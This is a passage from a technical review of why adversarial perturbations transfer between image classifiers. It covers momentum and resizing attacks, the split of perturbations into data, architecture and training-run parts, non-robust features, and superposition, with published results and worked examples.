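If overfitting comes from details that change along the attack's path, combining gradients from several points should reduce it. Dong and colleagues did this with momentum, a technique borrowed from network training. Their attack, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of the gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

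The total starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, written ‖·‖₁, keeps unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor μ controls how quickly the attack discounts old gradients. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 it gives every past gradient equal weight. Transfer was best near μ = 1.

If one pixel's normalised gradient is 3, 2, −1 and 2 over four steps, in arbitrary units, I-FGSM moves the pixel up, up, down and up, a net change of two steps up. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM's running totals are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so it moves the pixel up all four times. The negative gradient at the third step, which may reflect a local detail of the source network, doesn't change the direction of the pixel's movement.

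With momentum, the share of adversarial examples made on Inception v3 that also fooled Inception v4 rose from 22.8% to 48.8%, while success on Inception v3 stayed at 100%. Dong and colleagues found that successive perturbations pointed in more similar directions than they did with I-FGSM. As they acknowledged, this consistency gives the final perturbation a larger L2 norm, as in the one-pixel example, and the larger norm may itself help transfer. Their experiments don't separate the effect of the more consistent directions from that of the larger norm.

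At each step, the attack from Xie and colleagues has a one-half chance of enlarging the current image from 299 pixels a side to a random size of up to 329 and padding it with zeros to 330. It then computes the gradient through this transformation and updates the image at its original size. Directions that work at many sizes and positions accumulate more consistently across steps than those that depend on the exact position of a few pixels, which often stop working after resizing.

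They used a perturbation budget of 15 and 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly. The table gives their results with a 152-layer ResNet as the source.

| Attack | Success on the source | Transfer to Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.2% | 34.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.1% | 20.8% |
| I-FGSM with random resizing | 99.2% | 53.8% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.0% | 50.1% |
| I-FGSM with both | 99.2% | 78.9% |

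The two methods help more together than separately, which suggests that they don't just correct the same fault. They also respond differently to extra steps. When Xie and colleagues attacked several networks at once with random resizing, transfer kept rising as they increased the number of steps from 15 to 31. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) increased the steps from 10 to 50 in an attack that combined momentum with transformations, and success on undefended networks rose by 6.9% on average. On defended networks, success rose at first and then fell. According to *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), MI-FGSM doesn't benefit from more steps because it accumulates too much gradient. With μ = 1, the total eventually becomes so large that a new gradient can hardly change its sign.

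*The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that random transformations reduce transfer when the source is a robust network, one hardened against adversarial perturbations, and that resizing causes most of the reduction.

### Targeted attacks need more steps

Making a network that the attacker can't examine output a chosen label is much harder than causing any error. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued in *On Success and Simplicity* that researchers had made the task look even harder by stopping attacks too early. Simple attacks transferred surprisingly well without extra data or specially trained networks when they ran for long enough. Zhao et al. also replaced cross-entropy with a loss that simply raises the chosen label's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

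*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports how often the chosen label transferred after 20, 100 and 300 steps of this logit attack. For one pair of networks, it transferred on 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8% of images. For a harder pair, the rates were 3.1%, 8.6% and 10.9%. In both cases, a test that stopped at 20 steps would have missed more than half of the transfer measured at 300 steps.

These attacks also used momentum and random transformations, and extra steps improve transfer little without varied inputs. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) measured targeted transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 at several points between 10 and 400 steps. I-FGSM never exceeded 0.2%, with or without momentum. With random resizing, the rate rose from 0.2% at 10 steps to 1.7% at 200. The paper's own method adds a small disturbance against the attack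 at each step, so the attack has to find a perturbation that still works when changed slightly. Combined with resizing, this method reached 3.8% at 100 steps and 7.9% at 400.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast after 200 steps. Plain I-FGSM with cross-entropy produced the chosen label for 92.4% of images on ResNet-50, the source, but for at most 1% on each of five other networks. Adding momentum, resizing and gradient smoothing raised transfer to DenseNet-121 from 0.5% to 38.2%. The overfitting explanation is more convincing here than for untargeted attacks, because the plain attack had plenty of steps and still worked almost only on the source.

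### One step or many in 2026

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares more than a hundred transfer attacks, usually with ResNet-50 as the source. FGSM fooled the seven other undefended networks on an average of 28.5% of images, and I-FGSM on 19.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, but their I-FGSM uses the conventional step size, which is the budget divided by the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues used the same source architecture and budget but took 20 steps of 4/255, and got very different results.

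| Attack from ResNet-50 | Study | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Wang and colleagues | 54.6% | 48.2% | 32.8% |
| I-FGSM, 10 steps of 1.6/255 | Wang and colleagues | 36.5% | 33.6% | 17.7% |
| I-FGSM, 20 steps of 4/255 | Zhang and colleagues | 76.4% | 77.3% | 34.8% |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps of 1.6/255 | Wang and colleagues | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% |

The comparison between studies is rough because they may have used different trained weights, and newer versions of ResNet are harder to fool. But Zhang and colleagues also found that I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM within their experiments. The old claim therefore holds for I-FGSM with few, small steps, but probably not for I-FGSM in general.

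Improved iterative attacks transfer far better than FGSM. Averaged over the same seven networks, MI-FGSM succeeded on 34.3% of images, and adding random resizing raised this to 50.9%. The benchmark's most successful input-transformation attack, OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations, reached 96.5%. Such attacks often compute many gradients per step, so ten steps of one attack can require far more computation than ten steps of another. Differences between attacks can also disappear when the target network is defended. One network trained on perturbed images misclassified about 40% of images under each of FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM.

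### What averaging on one network can't remove

Momentum and random transformations both combine gradients from a single source, which limits what they can correct. Suppose the source's gradient at step t is

∇Lₜ = u + r + eₜ

where u is a direction that other networks share, r is peculiar to the source but the same at every step, and eₜ is peculiar to the source and changes from step to step. The average over T steps is

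u + r + (e₁ + … + e_T) / T

If the changing parts are unrelated to one another, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The constant part r doesn't shrink at all.

For example, suppose u, r and eₜ are perpendicular, with lengths 1, 2 and 3. A single gradient then has a cosine of 1/√(1 + 4 + 9), or about 0.27, with the shared direction u. Averaging over ten steps raises the cosine to 0.41. More steps can't raise it above 1/√5, or about 0.45, because averaging doesn't remove r.

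Random transformations can go somewhat further by making part of r vary. For instance, sensitivity to a pattern at one exact position is constant along an ordinary attack path but changes when the image shifts. Any sensitivity that stays the same under resizing and shifting will remain in the average, however many transformed copies the attack uses.

Removing the remainder r requires gradients from other networks, because their peculiarities differ. When Dong and colleagues attacked three networks together and tested the result on Inception v3, I-FGSM succeeded 72.1% of the time and FGSM 45.7%. Running more attack steps on a single source network can't show whether r comes from the architecture, the training data or the randomness of the training run, including the starting weights.

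## Splitting a perturbation by its causes: data, architecture and training randomness

A perturbation computed on one network can be thought of as the sum of a part from the training data, a part from the architecture and a part from the randomness of that network's training run. Other networks trained on the same data should respond to the data part, and networks with the same architecture should also respond to the architecture part. The run-specific part should work only on the source network. This idea grew out of a simpler one, that an input gradient is a useful signal plus noise.

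### Noise-reduced gradients

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, argued that the loss of a trained network is rough at small scales, so the gradient at one exact point partly reflects bumps that other networks don't have. They replaced the gradient with its average over random points near the image:

G(x) = average of ∇L(x + ξ, y) over random ξ

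Each entry of ξ is normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 15 on the 0–255 scale. Averaging the source's gradient over more noisy copies increased its cosine with the target's ordinary gradient. Averaging also raised the share of images on which perturbations from DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-152, from 50.1% with I-FGSM to 80.6%, with both methods using 100 gradient computations per image.

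Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, write the ordinary gradient g as a sum of two terms:

g = αG + βh

Here α and β are numbers and h is perpendicular to G. Moving an image a small step along either G or h fooled ResNet-34, the source network. On DenseNet-121, a small step along G still changed the prediction, but even a large step along h did not.

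This split doesn't separate causes because, like averaging over attack steps, it leaves in G any peculiarity of the source network that stays the same near the image. In a related paper on noise-reduced gradients, the same researchers proposed that a perturbation has one component specific to the starting weights and another that depends on the data and accounts for most of the transfer. In *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) objected that this proposal had neither theoretical nor empirical support. They set out to test it and added a component for the architecture.

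### Attacking retrained copies

He and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks in separate runs. They attacked the first network, M₁, to get an ordinary perturbation δ. Next they attacked the average of the other nine, which means that they looked for one perturbation that raised the loss of the networks' combined output:

s = attack on (M₂ + … + M₁₀) / 9

The peculiarities of nine separate runs should largely cancel in the average, leaving what the runs have in common. Finally, they projected δ onto s and subtracted the projection. The remainder n is the run-specific part:

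n = δ − (δ · s / ‖s‖²) s

For example, let δ = (3, 1, −2) and s = (1, 1, 0). Then δ · s = 4 and ‖s‖² = 2, so the projection of δ onto s is 2s = (2, 2, 0) and the remainder is n = (1, −1, −2). The dot product n · s is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the two are perpendicular.

The experiments used the first 2,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and ten-step I-FGSM. The L-infinity budget was 0.03 for pixel values between −1 and 1, or about 4 on the 0–255 scale. To save computation, He and colleagues trained each network for only ten epochs (passes through the training data). They tested the perturbations on five more copies not used to compute them, and repeated the experiment with DenseNet-121. The table gives fooling ratios, which measure how often a perturbation changes the label a network predicts.

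| Architecture | Perturbation | Source network | Nine averaged copies | Unseen copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary, δ | 68.3% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Shared, s | 63.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Run-specific, n | 60.2% | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary, δ | 70.0% | 47.1% | 49.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | Shared, s | 64.3% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | Run-specific, n | 64.9% | 27.1% | 29.6% |

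For ResNet-18, the run-specific part fooled its own network almost as often as the ordinary perturbation did, but fooled unseen copies less than half as often. The shared perturbation fooled the source network on 63.7% of images, although the attack had never used that network. These rates depend on the perturbation budget. When He and colleagues doubled it to 0.06, the run-specific part fooled unseen copies on 40.0% of images, so it is not entirely specific to one run.

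### How much of the perturbation is shared

The shared perturbation in the table is a full-strength attack, and only a small component of δ points in its direction. He and colleagues scaled n and s to length 1 and calculated how much of each was needed to rebuild δ for ResNet-18. The answer was about 1.319 of the run-specific direction and 0.386 of the shared one. Because the subtraction makes these directions perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem gives the length of δ:

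‖δ‖ = √(1.319² + 0.386²) ≈ 1.374

The alignment between δ and s is therefore 0.386/1.374, or about 0.28, which is an angle of 74°. The shared part accounts for 0.28², or 8%, of the squared length of δ, and the run-specific part for the other 92%. This alignment is modest but well above chance. Mądry and colleagues likewise described the input gradients of networks with different random starts as "somewhat correlated".

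Removing that 8% left the perturbation 96% as long as the original but reduced its fooling ratio on unseen copies from 46.7% to 20.3%.

The figure of 0.28 compares one network with the consensus of nine others. Two individual networks probably agree less, because both perturbations contain run-specific parts. To estimate by how much, suppose that every perturbation is a common vector plus an independent run-specific part of fixed length, and that attacking an average of networks gives the average of their perturbations. If the typical cosine between two copies is c, the cosine between one copy and the average of nine others is

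c / √(c + (1 − c)/9)

This equals 0.28 when c is about 0.135, so on these assumptions the common vector makes up about 13.5% of the squared length of δ. The direct calculation gives only 8% because s still contains some noise after averaging over nine networks, and so only approximates the common direction. For the same reason, subtracting the projection would leave about 40% of the common vector in the part treated as run-specific.

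This may be one reason why that part still fooled unseen copies on about one image in five. He and colleagues' results with fewer networks are consistent with this. The run-specific part fooled unseen copies on 29.2% of images when they used three networks in total, 24.6% with five and 20.3% with ten.

The ordinary perturbation contains 3.4 times as much of the run-specific direction as of the shared one, and He and colleagues tested whether other mixtures would transfer better. They changed every pixel by the full budget, using only the mixture's sign, so all the perturbations had the same size. With equal amounts of both directions, the attack fooled the source as often as the ordinary perturbation did (69.8%), and its success on unseen copies rose from 51.0% to 56.4%. With 1.5 times as much of the shared direction, it fooled the source on 69.4% of images and unseen copies on 62.8%. Ordinary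 I-FGSM therefore uses more of the run-specific direction than is necessary to fool its source.

### Separating architecture from data

The shared perturbation combines the effects of the data and the architecture. To separate them, He and colleagues trained copies of four convolutional designs: ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and SENet-18. For each design, they computed s by attacking four copies together. They then attacked twelve networks of the other three designs, using s as the attack's starting point. The result, d, estimates the data part. Another projection gives the architecture part, a:

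a = s − (s · d / ‖d‖²) d

The next table gives fooling ratios on new copies that they hadn't used to compute the perturbations.

| Design attacked | Architecture part, same design | Architecture part, other designs | Data part, same design | Data part, other designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 36.9% | 30.3% | 54.8% | 60.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.1% | 26.0% | 57.2% | 55.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 44.8% | 26.2% | 59.5% | 58.3% |
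| SENet-18 | 38.6% | 29.8% | 54.8% | 63.8% |

The architecture part always worked better on its own architecture than on others, by 7 to 19 percentage points. It also contained some noise from particular training runs. ResNet-18's architecture part fooled the four copies used to compute it on 52.4% of images, but new copies on only 36.9%.

Architecture can matter much more than this. In Wu and Zhu's ImageNet experiments, I-FGSM perturbations from VGG-13 fooled VGG-16, a slightly deeper version of the same design, on 90.7% of images, but fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%. Perturbations from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7%. Wu and Zhu consider this asymmetry a problem for explanations of transfer based on model similarity, because similarity is symmetric. The asymmetry is consistent with the three-part account if VGG-13's perturbations contain a larger architecture part than DenseNet-121's.

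The experiment can't show that the "data part" d comes only from the data, because He and colleagues trained all their networks on CIFAR-10. This part contains whatever stays the same when the training run and architecture change, which could include tendencies common to all convolutional networks or to all networks trained with the same procedure.

### Averages over more networks

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) averaged the perturbations of 270 ImageNet networks with many different architectures, which should remove most of both the run-specific and architecture parts. It compared the average with an I-FGSM perturbation from a single ResNet-50, changing every pixel by the same size in both cases. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the clean images correctly. The single perturbation reduced this to 63.3%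 and the average one to 13.2%, even though ResNet-50 was one of the test networks. People shown only the average perturbation, scaled up to be visible, picked the right label for the original photograph from 20 options 80.7% of the time. So the part that many networks share is related to the object in the image.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, applied the same idea to input gradients, using those of the network's raw output for a label. They trained 30 networks of one architecture, then computed the mean gradient μ for each image and the standard deviation σ of each pixel's gradient across the networks. They call ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ the signal-to-noise ratio. For ResNet-18, it averaged 0.56 on CIFAR-10 and 0.59 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, so the noise was stronger than the signal. The mean gradient's share of the squared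 length is

ratio² / (1 + ratio²)

which is roughly a quarter for both datasets. That is more than the 8% to 13.5% for He and colleagues' perturbations, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a finished perturbation also reflects ten rounds of taking signs and clipping.

These measurements also help test whether averaging around an image, as Wu and colleagues did, can replace averaging over networks. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* proves bounds suggesting that such smoothing makes gradients more stable to the randomness of training but less faithful to the network's actual gradient. The gains can be small in practice. Woerl and colleagues added Gaussian smoothing to integrated gradients, a method that already averages gradients along a path to the image. For ResNet-18, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.74 to 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.68, on Imagenette.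 They calculate that averaging over 30 separately trained networks raises the ratio about 5.5-fold.

### Assumptions behind the three parts

Any vector can be split into a component along a chosen direction and a perpendicular remainder, so the formulas always give an answer. Whether the components correspond to separate causes depends on several assumptions.

He and colleagues assume that the three parts are perpendicular, since unrelated vectors with thousands of entries nearly always are. They tested this by subtracting α times the projection, where α = 1 is the original method. The gap between the fooling ratios on the source and on the nine averaged copies was largest at α = 1.2, where it was 40.6 points. This is only weak evidence that the true parts aren't quite perpendicular, because the results at α = 1 are inconsistent. The test gave 52.7% on the source and 16.6% on the copies,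 a gap of 36.1 points. The main experiment gave 60.2% and 19.8% for what should be the same perturbation, and that gap of 40.4 points is almost the same as the largest one in the test. An optimum above 1 could also occur if the ordinary subtraction leaves some of the common vector behind.

The method also treats an attack on the average of several networks as equivalent to the average of separate attacks. The two would be equivalent if the loss and the attack were linear, but neither is. If two networks give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.20, but the loss for their average probability is 0.69. Taking signs causes another discrepancy. If three networks have gradients of 5, −1 and −1 for some pixel, the average gradient is positive, so a joint attack raises the pixel, although two of the three separate attacks would lower it.

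A further assumption is that the run-specific parts average to zero over many runs. The justification given by He and colleagues is that the random starting weights come from a distribution centred on zero. This doesn't follow, because training changes the weights in a non-linear way. However, if the shared part is defined as the average over all possible runs, the deviations from it average to zero by definition. This is harder for architectures. As Woerl and colleagues point out, there is no obvious general set of architectures to average over, and a data part estimated from four convolutional designs might change if a very different design were added.

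If networks share a common vector and their deviations from it are independent, the average cosine between their vectors shouldn't be negative. *FlyHack* (2026) reports a mean cosine of −0.08 between the input gradients of convolutional networks of the same size with different seeds. This average covers only three pairs of networks, so it is weak evidence against a common vector. Perturbations of a fixed size still transferred between these networks half the time. In the same experiments, 50 trained copies of a model of the fly's visual system had a mean cosine of 0.14 and a transfer rate of 61%.

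Ten epochs is also a short training run; Summers and Dinneen trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 500. Short training could make the shared part look larger than it would be in fully trained networks. BenShmuel found that the first updates to two networks' first-layer weights were already correlated, with average angles of 74° to 76°, even when the networks saw different images. The resulting alignment was stronger with some training algorithms than with others, and BenShmuel warns that it may persist and bias later measurements of transfer. But longer training might also make the networks more alike by teaching them more of the same patterns. The study by He and colleagues didn't vary the length of training, so its results don't show whether longer training would shrink or enlarge the shared part.

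### Starting weights and the rest of the training run

He and colleagues attribute the run-specific part to random initialization. But retraining a network normally changes the data order and other random choices as well as the starting weights, and their experiment didn't vary the starting weights and data order separately. The run-specific part, which accounts for 92% of the squared length, therefore can't be attributed to the starting weights alone.

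The part caused by training randomness may not be divisible into a contribution from the starting weights and one from the data order. When Summers and Dinneen varied every source of randomness at once, the outputs of two networks on clean images had a correlation of 0.871, practically the same as the 0.872 they measured when only the starting weights differed. If each source contributed separately, varying them all should have made the networks less alike. They attribute this to instability, meaning that training amplifies any small difference, whether or not it is in the starting weights. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 epochs and only then let the randomness differ, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as if it had differed from the beginning.

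Woerl and colleagues made a similar comparison for input gradients, in which the starting weights had some effect of their own. The signal-to-noise ratio of ResNet-18 gradients was 0.694 when the networks had different starting weights, and 0.830 when they had the same starting weights and only the randomness during training differed. If we treat these averages as describing one typical image, the formula above gives a drop from about 67% to 59% in the share of the squared length that varies between runs. Fixing the starting weights therefore removed only about an eighth of the variation. Changing the training algorithm had a larger effect on the ratio, which rose from 0.59 to 0.79 on Imagenette when Woerl and colleagues replaced Adam, which adapts its step size for each weight, with plain stochastic gradient descent.

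## Why networks with different starting weights still share vulnerabilities

Some perturbations made for one network also fool networks trained from different random weights, so something other than the starting weights must lead them to similar weaknesses. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training data, the way networks store what they learn, and the first few training steps. These explanations are compatible, but some have much better evidence than others.

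### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their premise is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. They add that image datasets contain many such patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Since these patterns belong to the data, networks trained separately on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that reverses them for one network should therefore often fool another.

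In their definitions, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for each image:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

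For example, suppose one pixel is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images. Each of another 1,000 pixels equals 0.02 times the label plus independent, zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. One of these pixels alone is almost useless, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.006, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. Moving every pixel by 0.04 against the label usually reverses the sign of the average and barely affects the first pixel. Any network that relies on the average is vulnerable to this perturbation, whatever its starting weights.

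To test whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that all seemed to have the wrong label. For each training image, they chose a target class, computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and relabelled the perturbed image to match. For example, a picture of a dog might be perturbed slightly towards "cat" and labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

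| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed-target version, every image from one class received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. A network that learned only what dogs visibly look like would call real dogs cats and score worse than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The network trained on these images scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something useful from the perturbations.

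The random-target result is weaker evidence than the fixed-target one. When visible features have no relation to the labels, a perturbation could faintly add a visible feature of the target class, and the new network could learn from it. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested this by training a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-target images, but only 6.8% after training on the fixed-target ones. Robust features therefore explain part of the random-target result, but Goh found no sign that they contributed to the fixed-target result.

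Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, which they computed with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often after ordinary training. This fits the idea that transfer depends on learning similar non-robust features. But five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture's general similarity to ResNet-50 could have raised both how much it learned and how often it was fooled.

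Another critic, Eric Wallace, suggested that the new networks were distilling (copying) the source network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the effect also appears across architectures, where weights cannot be copied. If the new networks were copying the source's features, that was what the hypothesis predicted. The result across architectures also rules out shared starting weights as the explanation.

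Separately trained classifiers may share weaknesses not only because of the data but also because they all learned to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features obtained by attacking ordinary classifiers became largely useless in self-supervised learning, in which networks learn from images without labels. The paper describes these features as shortcuts tied to a particular way of training.

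### Perturbations that teach nothing and don't transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations don't use features that other networks share. For a source network f, an image x with correct label y and a target label t, Nakkiran's attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term makes the source network output the target label. The second makes ten other networks, with the same architecture but new random starting weights, keep outputting the correct label. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 not used in the attack, and counted only the cases where it output the target label.

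| Attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | Success on the source | Success on a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% |

A network therefore has many weaknesses that new training runs don't reproduce, and an attacker can fool it using these alone. He and colleagues likewise found that the run-specific part of a perturbation still fooled the source network. Ordinary PGD perturbations transfer because the loss doesn't penalize following the shared directions in the source network's gradient.

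When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelled-data experiment with the L-infinity version of the new attack, the trained network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% when the perturbations came from PGD. It had learned to associate the visible features with the wrong labels in its training set. The comparison is imperfect because the attack's second term also rewards perturbations that make the correct label more probable on the other ten networks. The attack may therefore have strengthened features of the original class as well as leaving out features of the target class.

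Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result but said they hadn't claimed that all adversarial perturbations come from useful features. They also argued that it supported their account of transfer, since new networks learned nothing useful from the perturbations that didn't transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls samples that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs".

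Nakkiran also built a dataset that had no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. It contained all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But once a ResNet-18 fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its prediction on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after one epoch of training. Overfitting can therefore create vulnerability by itself, although Nakkiran didn't report whether the perturbations for this dataset transferred between networks.

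### Interference between packed features

The account so far explains which patterns a perturbation reverses, but not how this happens inside the network. Two studies from 2025 propose superposition as a mechanism. A network is in superposition when one of its layers represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's output, and a layer can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some features must overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates the features it overlaps with. This interference stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose many small changes whose interference adds up.

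Suppose a linear network receives five numbers, one for each of five classes, and should name the class with the largest number. It can store only two numbers internally, so it gives each class a direction, v₁ to v₅, in a plane. It stores h = x₁v₁ + … + x₅v₅ and computes the score of class c as v_c · h. The best L2 perturbation for turning class 1 into class 2 changes input i in proportion to

vᵢ · (v₂ − v₁)

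Suppose network A places the five directions around a circle in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, each 72° from the next. Network B uses the same spacing but the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4.

| Input | Best change for network A | Best change for network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | −1.81 |
| 2 | +0.69 | +1.81 |
| 3 | +1.12 | −1.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.12 | +1.12 |

Network A's perturbation changes inputs 3 and 5 the most, although they have nothing to do with classes 1 and 2. Adding 0.2 times this perturbation to the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) makes A's scores for classes 1 and 2 equal. The first number is still the largest, at 0.86, and none of the others exceeds 0.23. The same perturbation doesn't change network B's scores at all, and the two columns are perpendicular. But if B had used A's order and rotated the whole circle, the two perturbations would have been identical, because only the angles between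 the directions matter.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) proved this last point for any rotation or reflection of the features. They also trained small linear networks on a similar task and found that PGD perturbations of these networks' inputs had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 with the theoretically best ones. In networks with enough internal dimensions to keep all the classes apart, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial perturbation that left the true answer unchanged.

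Their account predicts that transfer depends on how tightly the data determine the arrangement of the features. Features that often occur together should end up in positions where they interfere little, so strong correlations in the data should force every training run towards the same arrangement. For each type of data, Stevinson and colleagues tested this on 45 pairs of networks with different seeds. With independent inputs, the arrangement varied from seed to seed and only 5% of perturbations transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When a single cyclic pattern linked all the inputs, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

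The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, with a narrow layer just before the output. The overlaps between CIFAR-10 classes in this layer were similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps also predicted how a perturbation would affect the scores of classes other than the original and target ones, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions. The study doesn't report transfer rates between the vision transformers, so the evidence for a link between overlaps and transfer comes from the small linear networks.

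Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a sparse autoencoder to count the active features in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to break a layer's output into separate features. In the last group of layers, PGD perturbations activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did, while FGSM perturbations activated only 2% more. This suggests that repeated steps find combinations of features that a single step misses. The autoencoder also reconstructed layer outputs more accurately in adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But they had no way to directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they couldn't measure how much of its vulnerability comes from superposition.

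### Similar features in networks with different weights

In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wiedeman and Wang (2021) argue that networks trained on the same task compute almost the same internal features, up to a linear transformation and a shift. A perturbation that corrupts one network's features should then corrupt the other's in a corresponding way.

The first experiment tested whether a large distance between two networks' weights reduces transfer. Pairs of convolutional networks were trained in parallel on MNIST, with a loss term that pushed the squared distance between their weights towards a chosen value, from 1,000 to 3,000. FGSM perturbations transferred at least as often between distant networks as between close ones. One reason may be that distance between weights is a poor measure of how much the networks' computations differ. Reordering the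 units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, can move a network far away in weight space without changing its outputs.

The features, by contrast, were very similar. Wiedeman and Wang fed the same images to both networks, recorded the outputs of a late hidden layer as features, and used linear regression to predict the second network's features from the first's. The correlation was around 0.975 on average. (The paper prints "< 0.975" but treats the value as evidence of a very strong relationship, so the sign is probably a misprint.) The correlation was high however far apart the two networks' weights were, and it was also high for perturbed images.

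This correlation doesn't prove that similar features cause transfer. The differences between one handwritten digit and another dominate the correlation, and a small perturbation might act mainly through the part that the regression can't predict. Wiedeman and Wang therefore intervened by training pairs of networks to have less similar features. Let SS_total be the total variation of the second network's features around their average, and SS_res the variation left after the best linear prediction from the first network's features. Their decorrelation loss is

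L_R = log(SS_total + ε) − log(SS_res + ε)

where ε, here 0.001, keeps the calculation stable. If the first network predicts 99% of the variation, the loss is about 4.6. If it predicts 60%, the loss is about 0.9. Both networks therefore have an incentive to learn features that the other's features don't predict. Wiedeman and Wang multiplied this loss by 0.05 and added it to the usual classification losses.

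Each network's features were summarised by their direction of greatest variation. The summaries of two ordinarily trained networks shared 99.1% of their variation, compared with 60.5% after decorrelated training. With decorrelated training, transfer fell considerably for FGSM and PGD, under L-infinity and L2 budgets, and in both convolutional and fully connected networks. The reduction was smaller for large perturbations, perhaps because these no longer resembled anything in the training data. Average accuracy on clean images rose from 94.5% to 95.4% for the convolutional networks and fell from 98.2% to 96.2% for the fully connected ones, so poorer classification can't easily explain the fall in transfer.

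This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because changing the similarity of the features changed transfer. It also suggests that networks can solve the same task with less similar features but usually don't unless they are trained to. However, the experiments used only MNIST, and harder datasets might allow fewer alternative features. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* later applied the same loss to networks that classify recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

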